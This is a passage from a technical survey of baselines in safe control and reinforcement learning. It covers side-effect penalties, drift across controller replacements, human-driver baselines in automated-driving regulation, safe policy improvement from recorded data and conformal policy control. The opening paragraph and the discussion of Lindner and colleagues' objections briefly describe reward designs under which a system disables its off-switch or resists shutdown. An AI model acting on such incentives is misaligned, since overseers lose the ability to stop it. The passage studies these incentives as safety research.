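The choice of baseline also affected whether a system would let people turn it off. In another test, the system could disable a switch that would otherwise end the run before the system reached its goal. With the starting state as the baseline, it left the switch alone. With the inaction baseline, it disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses of reachability, but not if the penalty counted both losses and gains. Krakovna and colleagues had no results of their own for stepwise inaction in this test.

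Stepwise inaction has a different weakness, in that it can miss delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step and will break whether or not the robot does anything more. Researchers therefore simulate what would follow if the robot did nothing from now on, and compare it with what would have followed if it had also done nothing in the last step. The robot is then penalized when it lets go of the vase.

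Vika shows that this repair is incomplete. Suppose a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light further along the road. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means continuing at the same speed and hitting the pedestrian. When the car accelerates, the method predicts the collision and penalises the car by the same amount whether or not it later stops. At the light, hitting the pedestrian is already the default, so it adds no further penalty, while braking would count as a deviation.

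The inaction baseline compares the car with one that never set off, so the car avoids the penalty for hitting the pedestrian by stopping at the light. Stopping is a form of offsetting, since it undoes the earlier acceleration, and here it is what the designer wants. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) therefore proposes keeping the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent undesirable offsetting. If the robot earns a reward at every step for which the vase is intact, it has no reason to put the vase back.

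Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh real side effects that occur after the task is done. Some tasks have no clear end. And a system that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being turned off. Vika also suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the system earns a reward, which works only if rewards are rare and mark real progress.

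The harm constraint of Vaskov and colleagues avoids the red-light problem because it uses the largest harm measured from any state on the trip, including the start. Even if the default is to do nothing, a learner that accelerates and hits the pedestrian has done harm when measured from the start, because a parked car would have hit nobody.

This works only if the trip includes the moment when the danger arose. If a human accelerates and hands over control just before the light, the car is already moving when every comparison begins. Doing nothing would then also lead to a collision, so with that baseline the controller's collision again doesn't count against it. It would count if the baseline were to brake.

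The harm constraint also measures how bad an outcome is, not how different it is from the default's. An intact vase is no worse than a broken one, so there is nothing to offset. Lindner and colleagues describe a problem that penalizing difference can cause where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. Almost every action then leads to a state far from the baseline, so a system with a heavy penalty does nothing, and one with a light penalty can cause serious side effects.

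### Small losses that add up

When a new controller passes its comparison, it often becomes the baseline for the next one. If each comparison allows a small loss, the losses can accumulate. Suppose a car approaches the wall on the middle road at 20 m/s, and the original controller starts braking at 40 metres, just in time to stop. The rule for replacements is that a new controller may hit the wall at most 2 m/s faster than the one before. If each new controller uses the whole allowance by braking a little later, the result is as follows:

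| Controller | Starts braking at | Hits the wall at |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 m | 0 m/s |
| 1st replacement | 39.6 m | 2 m/s |
| 2nd replacement | 38.4 m | 4 m/s |
| 5th replacement | 30 m | 10 m/s |
| 8th replacement | 14.4 m | 16 m/s |
| 10th replacement | never | 20 m/s |

All ten replacements pass, even though the last one doesn't brake. A percentage limit has a similar effect. If each controller must keep at least 95% of its predecessor's performance, ten replacements can reduce performance to $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the original.

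The same bound applies to counterfactual harm. If $v_i$ is the violation under controller $i$ on a given trip, then after $k$ replacements

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, v_k - v_0)\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, v_i - v_{i-1})\big].$$

With an allowance of $\varepsilon$ per replacement, the total harm relative to the original can reach $k\varepsilon$, as it does in the table. If the allowance is zero, the total is also zero. But in practice engineers estimate harm from a limited number of tests, and the errors in those estimates add up too. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a controller that breaks the rule, the chance of at least one mistake in ten replacements is about 40% when the errors are independent, and can be as high as 50% when they are not.

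Comparing every new controller with the original prevents this. In the example, the second replacement would fail because it hits the wall 4 m/s faster than the original. But a permanent baseline becomes a weaker test as controllers improve. If the current controller has half as many crashes as the original, a replacement could double that number and still pass. Engineers can instead set two limits, one relative to the original and one relative to the best controller so far. Alternatively, they can halve the allowance at each replacement, so that the total never exceeds twice the first allowance.

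Drift can occur even when each change looks like an improvement. In the tuberculosis example, a hospital that kept updating its standard of care returned to its original treatment after three changes.

### The competent and careful human driver

Regulators of automated driving have chosen a human as their baseline. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's speed and its position in its lane. It sets numerical limits for some situations, such as a minimum distance of 26.7 metres to the vehicle ahead at 60 km/h. For other situations, the original text (reproduced in the legal database Lexploria) requires the system to reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

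This standard is stricter than one based on the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But the competent and careful driver is hypothetical, so nobody can look up what that driver did in a given emergency. Regulation 157 therefore includes two computer models of such a driver in an annex on critical traffic situations. Engineers can run a model through a simulated emergency, and if the model avoids the crash, they can treat that crash as preventable.

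Researchers checked the two models against 38 near-crashes in which another vehicle had cut in, taken from SHRP2, an American study that recorded everyday driving. They replayed the events with each model in place of the driver. Both models behaved rather differently from the people, and one generally braked later than the drivers had.

A model that brakes late is a weak baseline. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the gap shrinks by more than 8 metres for each half-second of delay. If the model crashes where a real driver did not, using it as the baseline means classifying a preventable crash as unpreventable. The sample covers only one type of conflict and includes only drivers who avoided a crash, so it can't show how often people in general would have crashed.

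Early driver models for the regulation also allowed only two responses to danger: no reaction or full braking. Careful drivers often act sooner, for instance by slowing down beside a queue that another car might pull out of. If the comparison begins when the other car cuts in, it leaves out this earlier caution.

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles have the same limitation, although they set a demanding standard for the reaction itself. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the *time to collision*, the time until impact at the current closing speed $v$, is at least

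$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the maximum deceleration, $\rho$ the reaction time and $\tau$ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle whose occupants wear seat belts, the rules set $\beta$ = 6 m/s², $\rho$ = 0.1 seconds and $\tau$ = 0.3 seconds, which gives a limit of 1.64 seconds at a closing speed of 60 km/h. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

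No human reacts to a cut-in within a tenth of a second. The same rules elsewhere allow other traffic 1.5 seconds to react when an automated vehicle turns into its path. With that reaction time and equally hard braking, the limit would be 3.04 seconds. Between 1.64 and 3.04 seconds, the automated vehicle must therefore avoid collisions that a driver with that reaction time could not avoid by braking.

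However, the formula takes the closing speed as given, so approaching faster can exempt a vehicle from having to avoid a crash. Suppose a car cuts in 20 metres ahead. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the time to collision is 1.2 seconds, which is below the limit, so the formula does not require the vehicle to avoid the crash. If the vehicle had approached 20 km/h more slowly, the time to collision would have been 1.8 seconds and the limit 1.18 seconds, so it would have had to avoid it. Other clauses partly make up for this by requiring anticipatory driving, and by requiring emergency braking or steering to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions.

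The EU's overall safety target is also based partly on human driving. Manufacturers must set their own criteria for acceptable risk, taking into account any available information on accidents, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the technology. Because they must consider the state of the technology, the standard can rise as automated vehicles improve.

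A footnote in the rules suggests a limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit from its road record alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take five and a half years to accumulate those hours. Manufacturers therefore have to rely heavily on simulations and models before a system goes on sale.

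For automated parking, the EU has replaced the cut-in formula with an absolute requirement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since March 2026, requires a self-parking vehicle to avoid colliding with anything in its path. At its top speed of 30 km/h, the vehicle needs about 8 metres to stop, using the braking figures above. If a person could step out from behind a pillar 4 metres ahead, the vehicle must be travelling at no more than about 20 km/h. The requirement therefore limits the vehicle's speed before a hazard appears, which the cut-in formula does not. This is practical in a car park because driving slowly has few drawbacks there.

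The human baseline will soon apply more widely. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Such systems must match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, member countries have six months to object to the draft, which will become Regulation 185 unless more than a fifth of them do. It therefore can't come into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News reported that the rules would probably take effect in about a month.

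Regulation 185 will leave more of the comparison to manufacturers. According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the regulation relies less on tests with fixed pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in service and its *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. A manufacturer that uses a driver model in its safety case will also have to justify the model, because a model that reacts too slowly would make the system look safer than it is.

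## Improving on a baseline from recorded data

A company that has used one controller for years has a long record of what the controller did and what happened next, and may want to use that record to compute a better one. Testing candidates in real use could be dangerous, and there may be no simulator accurate enough to replace those tests. *Safe policy improvement* is the problem of choosing a new policy from the records alone, with a guarantee that it won't perform much worse than the old one. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, mention crop management and clinical tests, where results can take years to arrive, so a bad policy could do damage for a long time before anyone noticed.

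The policy that produced the records is the *behaviour policy*. It is usually also the baseline, because the learned controller is meant to improve on the old controller that produced the data.

### The guarantee

As before, $\mu$ is the baseline and $J$ the expected discounted reward, or *return*, in the real environment. For a new policy $\pi$, the guarantee is

$$P\big(J(\pi) \ge J(\mu) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

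The margin $\zeta$ is how far the new policy may fall short of the baseline, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. The uncertainty comes from the records, since any method can fail on an unlucky sample of trips. With $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, at most 5% of the samples the baseline could have produced may lead to a policy more than 0.1 worse than the baseline.

"Safe" here means "not much worse than the baseline in expected return", so dangerous states matter only if the return counts them. Suppose a trip earns 5 points for comfort under the baseline and 6 under the new policy, and a crash subtracts 100 points. The baseline crashes once in 10,000 trips and the new policy once in 1,000. Their average scores are 4.99 and 5.90, so the new policy passes even with a margin of zero, although it crashes ten times as often. If a crash subtracts 10,000 points instead, the averages are 4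 and −4, and the new policy fails for any margin below 8.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) makes the same point about the word "safe". The method assumes the baseline is safe and guarantees only an approximate improvement on it, so the paper adds a shield to enforce separate safety requirements.

### Keeping the baseline where records are thin

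The obvious way to use the records is to build a model from them. If $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the records show action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ is how often state $s'$ came next, the estimated probability of moving to $s'$ is $N(s,a,s')/N(s,a)$. A computer can then find the best policy for this model. But an action that was recorded only once, and happened to succeed, looks as if it always succeeds, and optimisation favours actions that the model overrates in this way.

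An earlier method, from *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016), considers every model compatible with the recorded data and picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline across these models. The baseline is one of the options and has an advantage of zero over itself, so the chosen policy can't do worse than the baseline if the true environment is among the models. Finding this policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

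Laroche and colleagues proposed a simpler method, *baseline bootstrapping*, which departs from the baseline only where there is enough data:

1. Count how often each pair of a state and an action appears in the records.
2. Estimate the next-state probabilities and average rewards from these counts.
3. Mark every pair whose count is below a threshold $m$ as uncertain.
4. Starting from the baseline, use the estimated model to score each action by its expected return if the current policy takes over afterwards.
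5. In each state, keep the baseline's probabilities for the uncertain actions. Give all the remaining probability to the best-scoring action that is not uncertain.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the records contain 200 visits to a state in which a car is 60 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. It can brake fully, brake gently or coast until its next decision. With a threshold of 20, one update gives these results:

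| Action | Count | Baseline's probability | Estimated score | Probability after ordinary optimisation | Probability after baseline bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake fully | 140 | 70% | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Brake gently | 50 | 25% | 8 | 0% | 95% |
| Coast | 10 | 5% | 9 | 100% | 5% |

Coasting has the highest score, but that score is based on only ten trips, all of which may have been on dry roads. Ordinary optimisation would produce a controller that coasts every time. Baseline bootstrapping leaves coasting at 5% and shifts the other 95% to gentle braking, which raises the average estimated score from 6.65 to 8.05.

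The method also keeps rarely recorded actions that look bad. If coasting had a score of 3, the car would still coast 5% of the time. Laroche and colleagues therefore tested a relaxed version that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it. In this case the car would always brake gently. The relaxed version has no guarantee, although it performed better than the strict one in most of their tests.

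### Why the theorem needs so much data

The guarantee for the strict version comes from a theorem that gives the margin in terms of the threshold. Let $\hat J$ be the expected return in the estimated model, $V_{\max}$ the largest absolute value that a return can have, and $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy meets the guarantee with

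$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\mu)\big).$$

The first term allows for errors in the model, and the bracketed expression is the improvement the model predicts. If the predicted improvement is larger than the possible error, $\zeta$ is negative and the new policy is better than the baseline with high probability.

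The proof has three steps. First, with probability $1-\delta$, simultaneously for all pairs with at least $m$ records, the estimated next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of at most $\varepsilon$, the square root in the formula.

Next, the proof deals with the uncertain pairs, where the new policy copies the baseline. The records show where the baseline's behaviour leads, so the proof can treat a well-recorded action and everything the baseline does until the next well-recorded choice as one long action. Errors of $\varepsilon$ in these long actions change the policy's return by at most $2\varepsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. This step works only if the baseline produced the records.

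Finally, the estimate of the baseline's own return can be wrong by the same amount, which doubles the possible error in the comparison.

To see how much data this requires, one can set the predicted improvement to zero and solve for the threshold:

$$m = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}.$$

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) considers a small problem with four actions, $V_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 0.1$. The fraction is then 1.28 million, because the margin contributes a factor of 100 and the discount factor a factor of 400. With 100 states, the logarithm is about 78, so the threshold is about 100 million records for each of the 400 state-action pairs. At one decision a second, collecting that many records would take nearly 1,300 years, even if the baseline visited every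 pair equally often.

Most of the logarithm comes from $2^{|\mathcal S|}$, the number of possible subsets of next states. This term covers the worst case, in which an action can lead to any state. Wienhöft and colleagues avoid it by breaking each random move into a series of yes-or-no draws. The first draw decides whether the car goes to state 1. If it doesn't, the second decides whether it goes to state 2, and so on. Only the proof uses this conversion, so the computer never has to carry it out. The conversion replaces the expression in the logarithm with $8|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|^2/\delta$, so the threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it.

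For 100 states, this lowers the threshold to about 21 million records per pair. A tighter statistical bound lowers it further, but Wienhöft and colleagues still needed over 10 million, which they call infeasible in practice.

Researchers therefore choose the threshold by hand, often between 5 and 200, and calculate the margin afterwards. The margin can then be too large to be useful. In a 25-state test problem from Laroche and colleagues, where a return can't exceed 1, the theorem's error term is about 126 with a threshold of 20 and 90% confidence, so the theorem doesn't rule out any possible return.

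A low threshold also makes it easy to miss rare accidents. If an action causes a crash once in 50 tries, there is a 67% chance that 20 records of it contain no crash. The model then assigns the action no crash risk, and the method may switch to it completely. A heavier penalty for crashes doesn't help if the records contain none, and it raises $V_{\max}$. The data requirement grows with the square of $V_{\max}$, so if crashes determine $V_{\max}$, a penalty 100 times as large requires 10,000 times as much data for the same margin.

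### The 2019 experiments

Because the thresholds are chosen by hand, the case for baseline bootstrapping rests on experiments. Laroche and colleagues first used a 5-by-5 grid where the controller had to travel from one corner to the opposite one. Each move had a 75% chance of going in the intended direction, 10% of going to each side, and 5% of going backwards. The baseline had an expected return of 0.4, and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets and measured the average result over all runs and over the worst 1%.

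Ordinary optimisation improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes with very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data. A method that optimised for the worst case among models compatible with the data did even worse. Its policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were most plentiful, instead of moving to the goal.

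Another competing method subtracted a penalty from the reward for rarely recorded actions. It performed very well on average with a penalty weight of 0.003, but at 0.002 it behaved like ordinary optimisation, and at 0.004 its policies no longer headed for the goal. Even at the best setting, it produced some disastrous policies from small datasets. The relaxed version of baseline bootstrapping stayed above the baseline in its worst 1% of runs, and the strict version did slightly worse.

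Laroche and colleagues also collected the records with a policy that moved at random, which breaks an assumption of the theorem. Both versions still did better than their competitors, but they were not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and there were at most 20 recorded trips.

The advantage of baseline bootstrapping depended on the quality of the baseline. In randomly generated problems with 50 states, a poor baseline was easy to beat. Ordinary optimisation beat it safely, while baseline bootstrapping was too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the two bootstrapping versions were safe in the worst 1% of runs.

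The last test was a simulated helicopter that had to fly towards one corner of an area. Its position and speed vary continuously, so states almost never repeat. Laroche and colleagues counted nearby states as partial repeats, giving less weight to those further away, and used a neural network to score the actions. Without bootstrapping, the network did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs received the lowest possible score. With a threshold of at least 8, the new policy beat the baseline on average and in the worst 10% of runs. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks or partial counts, so it doesn't guarantee this result.

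Researchers still use the threshold rule. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) applies it to programs that learn games by training against one another. Each new strategy copies the old one wherever the recorded games offer too little data. The paper describes this as a guarantee that performance cannot fall below the baseline. That claim is stronger than the 2019 theorem, which allows both a margin below the baseline and a chance of failure.

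### A budget instead of a threshold

Under the threshold rule, 19 records allow no change to an action's probability, and 20 allow any change. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with an error budget $B$ for each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \mu(a \mid s)\big| \le B.$$

The error $e(s,a)$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so changing the probability of a rarely recorded action uses more of the budget.

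In the braking example, suppose the errors are 0.3 for full braking, 0.5 for gentle braking and 1.1 for coasting, and the budget is 0.4. Moving 10 percentage points from full to gentle braking uses 0.08 of the budget and raises the average score by 0.2. Moving them to coasting uses 0.14 and raises the score by 0.3, a smaller gain per unit of budget. The best update therefore uses the whole budget to move probability from full to gentle braking, and ends with 20% full braking, 75% gentle braking and 5% coasting. If coasting had an estimated score of 11, it would be the better use of the budget, and its probability would rise from 5% to about 34%, which the threshold rule would never allow with ten records.

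Nadjahi and colleagues prove that the loss is at most $B\,V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ if, in every state, the new policy's actions score at least as well on average as the baseline's. The scores are computed with the estimated model and assume that the baseline takes over afterwards. With a budget of $B = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the permitted loss is eight times the largest possible return, so this bound is also of little practical use.

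The algorithm meets the condition if it stops after one round of improvement. For more rounds, Nadjahi and colleagues relied on a different assumption, that the average error at the next step is less than $1/\gamma$ times the error at the current one. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that this assumption fails in very simple cases. Suppose an action with 100 records leads to either of two states with equal probability. Each state has about 50 records, so the error there is about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times as large. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05.

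The original claim that the soft method is provably safe was therefore wrong. Scholl and colleagues repaired the proof by imposing the condition on the scores in every round. But in their tests, a version without a proof performed best, and the provably safe versions needed huge amounts of data before their bounds became useful.

The error in the proof doesn't affect the measured results. On random problems with a strong baseline, Nadjahi and colleagues found that the soft method beat the threshold rule on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Stopping after one round, as the valid theorem requires, made the soft method no safer in practice and gave worse policies when there was plenty of data.

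### When nobody has the baseline as a formula

Baseline bootstrapping has to copy the baseline's action probabilities, but sometimes only its decisions are recorded. For example, a hospital's records show which drugs its doctors prescribed, but not the rule they used to choose them. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate these probabilities from how often the baseline took each action in each state. If a state never appears in the records, they give every action the same probability.

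The estimate adds a second error to the margin:

$$\hat\zeta = \zeta + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|\mathcal S||\mathcal A| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward for one step, $n$ is the number of recorded trips, and the confidence level falls to $1 - \delta - 2\delta'$. $n$ counts trips rather than steps because the steps within a trip depend on one another. With 50 states, four actions, $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta' = 0.05$, reducing the added term to 0.1 takes about 49 million trips.

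No choice of threshold can remove this term. Simão and colleagues point out that if one did, someone with no data could pretend that an optimal policy had produced the empty dataset and obtain a guarantee of doing almost as well as that policy.

Tests of the approach on the helicopter task used 1,000 sets of records for each size and method. The true baseline scored 2.27 on average. A neural network learned to imitate it from the records, and the threshold and soft methods used either the true baseline or this imitation. In the table, the share is the percentage of runs that beat the baseline's average, and the low score is the score that only 1% of runs fell below.

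| Method | 3,000 recorded steps: share, average, low score | 10,000 recorded steps: share, average, low score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 0.2%, 1.47, 0.75 | 3.2%, 1.88, 1.34 |
| Threshold, true baseline | 92.8%, 2.85, 1.90 | 99.2%, 3.34, 2.39 |
| Threshold, imitation | 58.2%, 2.29, 1.43 | 97.3%, 2.97, 2.15 |
| Soft, true baseline | 99.0%, 2.99, 2.31 | 100%, 3.54, 2.82 |
| Soft, imitation | 76.0%, 2.48, 1.71 | 99.6%, 3.30, 2.47 |
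| Penalty for rare actions | 0.6%, 0.37, −0.99 | 87.6%, 3.16, 0.23 |
| Ordinary deep learning | 0.1%, −0.77, −1.00 | 7.6%, 0.25, −1.00 |

With 10,000 steps, the imitation was almost as useful as the true baseline, even though it flew worse. With 3,000 steps, 42% of the policies that the threshold method produced using an imitated baseline fell short of the true baseline's average. Like a default policy cloned from good drivers, the imitation is least accurate where the method relies on it most.

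### Using known structure

When nobody can collect more records, the remaining option is to learn more from each one. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) does this for problems where certain probabilities are known to be equal, even though their values are unknown. On an icy surface, for instance, the chance of slipping may be the same everywhere. If the records contain 15 attempts to cross each of 20 identical icy squares, no square reaches a threshold of 200 attempts on its own, but pooling them gives 300 attempts, so every square passes.

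Engelen and colleagues also discard actions that can't be part of an optimal policy. For each state, they calculate the return the controller can guarantee even with the worst possible outcomes. They discard any action whose best possible return is below that guarantee, however few records of the action exist. The calculation requires only the rewards and a list of possible transitions, not their probabilities.

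They tested these ideas on five simulated tasks, with 1,024 random seeds per experiment. Pooling the counts reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in a grid world and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Discarding actions reduced it by a factor of about 100 in two other tasks. In a taxi task, the only one where both techniques applied, combining them worked best. A more exact way of finding useless actions was too slow to be practical. One program took six hours to establish that it could not discard any actions, and another had produced no result after twelve hours.

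Pooling also spreads mistakes, because a wrong estimate from the pooled records affects every state that shares it. In three of the five tasks, the worst runs fell below the baseline, and they fell further with pooling than without. A higher threshold lessened the problem in rock-paper-scissors while still reducing the amount of data needed.

Engelen and colleagues note that all these drops were within the permitted loss. But at 95% confidence, the permitted loss in rock-paper-scissors was about 41 points with a threshold of 200. Scores range from −20 for losing every round to 20 for winning every round, so even the largest possible drop, 40 points, is within the limit. With a threshold of 1,000, the permitted loss was about 19 points, or nearly one point per round.

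All of these guarantees depend on counting, which is difficult when a controller works from camera images or dozens of sensor readings. Current methods for such problems usually add a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, but give no guarantee relative to the baseline. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) measures how much the strength of this penalty matters for one widely used method on nine simulated locomotion tasks. The method averaged 66.6 over the range of stronger penalties tested and 19.3 over the range of the weakest ones.

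## Capping how far a new policy may depart from a safe one

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) have the user state a tolerance $\alpha$ for risk, such as a constraint violation in at most 10% of cases. The method then uses records of a safe policy to determine how far a new policy, trained by any method, may depart from it. With a penalty for departing from recorded actions, by contrast, someone has to choose the penalty's strength, and a given strength does not correspond to any particular risk.

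### Estimating one policy's risk from another's records

If the new policy takes an action twice as often as the safe policy does, each record of that action should count double when estimating the new policy's risk. Let $\mu$ be the safe policy, $\pi$ the new one and $\ell(s,a)$ the loss from taking action $a$ in state $s$, for example 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\ell(s,a)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}\,\ell(s,a)\Big].$$

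The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Both policies are known, so a computer can calculate it without a model of how the environment responds.

Take the earlier example of 200 records of a car 60 metres from the wall, and suppose four of them ended in a violation:

| Action | Records | Violations | Safe policy | New policy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake fully | 140 | 0 | 70% | 10% | 1/7 |
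| Brake gently | 50 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| Coast | 10 | 3 | 5% | 40% | 8 |

The safe policy has a violation rate of 4 in 200, or 2%. The estimated rate for the new policy is $(1\cdot2 + 3\cdot8)/200 = 13\%$, which is above a tolerance of 10%.

An engineer could create a range of policies between these two, estimate the risk of each and use the boldest one that appears to stay below 10%. But this choice favours policies whose risk the records happen to understate. Suppose ten candidates are all slightly too risky, and each has a 10% chance of looking safe. If the errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one looks safe. Estimates from the same records usually have related errors, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Decision theorists call this problem the *optimizer's curse*, and it occurs even if each estimate is right on average.

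### The capped policy

Prinster and colleagues create the intermediate policies with a cap $\beta$ on the likelihood ratio:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi(a \mid s),\; \beta\,\mu(a \mid s)\big).$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With $\beta = 2$, the caps are 140% for full braking, 50% for gentle braking and 10% for coasting. Taking the smaller of each cap and the new policy's probability gives 10%, 50% and 10%, which add up to 70%. After rescaling, the car brakes fully 14% of the time, brakes gently 71% of the time and coasts 14% of the time, compared with 40% coasting under the new policy. Because of the rescaling, an action's final probability can exceed $\beta$ times its probability under the safe policy. For gentle braking, it is 2.9 times.

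In this example, any cap of 1/7 or less gives the safe policy, and any cap of 8 or more gives the new one. A low cap gives the safe policy only if the new policy assigns some probability to every action the safe policy takes, which Prinster and colleagues assume. If the new policy never braked fully, no capped policy would either, and even under the smallest cap the car would brake gently 83% of the time and coast 17% of the time.

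Any finite cap also rules out actions that the safe policy never takes. If the safe policy only brakes, this method can't produce a policy that swerves.

### Conformal risk control

To choose $\beta$ without the selection bias, Prinster and colleagues adapt *conformal risk control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Conformal Risk Control*, 2022). This method adjusts a setting $\theta$, where higher values are more cautious. In one of the 2022 paper's examples, a program marks the pixels of a medical image that may belong to a polyp. A higher $\theta$ makes the program mark more pixels, and the loss is the share of the polyp that it misses.

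Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss on the $i$-th of $n$ cases with known answers, and let $B$ be the largest possible loss. The method chooses the smallest $\theta$ for which

$$\frac{L_1(\theta) + \dots + L_n(\theta) + B}{n+1} \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The extra $B$ allows for the next case, whose loss is still unknown and is therefore set to the worst possible value. With 99 cases, $B = 1$ and a tolerance of 10%, the recorded losses can total at most 9.

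The expected loss on the next case is then at most $\alpha$. Someone who knew the losses for all $n+1$ cases could pick the smallest setting that keeps their average within $\alpha$. If the cases come in random order, each is equally likely to be the next one, so the expected loss at this setting is at most $\alpha$. The real method counts the next case's unknown loss as the largest possible, so its setting is at least as cautious, and more caution never increases the loss. In the polyp test, with 1,000 known cases and a tolerance of 10%, the program missed 9.87% of polyp pixels on average.

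The last step of the proof fails if more caution can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever the tolerance. Lowering a policy's cap can increase its loss. In the braking example, the probability of gentle braking rises from 25% under the safe policy to 71% at $\beta = 2$, then falls to 50% under the new policy. If gentle braking were the only risky action, capping the new policy at 2 would make it more dangerous.

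One repair replaces each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same correction to the average loss. Correcting the average inflates the estimate less, but it previously had a guarantee only as the number of cases grew without limit. Prinster and colleagues correct the average and prove a guarantee for a finite number of cases.

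### Searching from cautious to bold

The search for $\beta$ starts at the safe end and raises the cap in small steps. It stops the first time the estimated risk exceeds $\alpha$, even if a bolder policy further on would pass. At each step the estimate is

$$\hat R(\beta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + w_{\max} B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_\beta(a_i \mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

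Here $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight that the next, unseen case could have. For the braking example, with $B = 1$, the results are:

| Cap $\beta$ | Brake fully | Brake gently | Coast | Estimated risk without allowance | With allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 71.4% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 62.5% | 25% | 8.8% | 11.0% |
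| 8 | 10% | 50% | 40% | 13.0% | 16.3% |

With a tolerance of 10%, the search stops at a cap of about 3.4, where the car coasts 22% of the time. Without the allowance, it would continue to a cap of 5. The allowance is larger for policies that depart further from the safe one, because they give more weight to actions with few records.

If even the lowest cap fails, the safe policy stays in place. This can happen because there are too few records. At a tolerance of 1%, the allowance alone exceeds the tolerance when there are fewer than 99 records, even if none contains a violation.

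The tolerance can also be well above the safe policy's own risk. In the example, the capped policy may cause violations five times as often as the safe policy does. A user who wanted no increase could set $\alpha$ to 2%, but the allowance would then permit no change.

### Drawing actions by rejection

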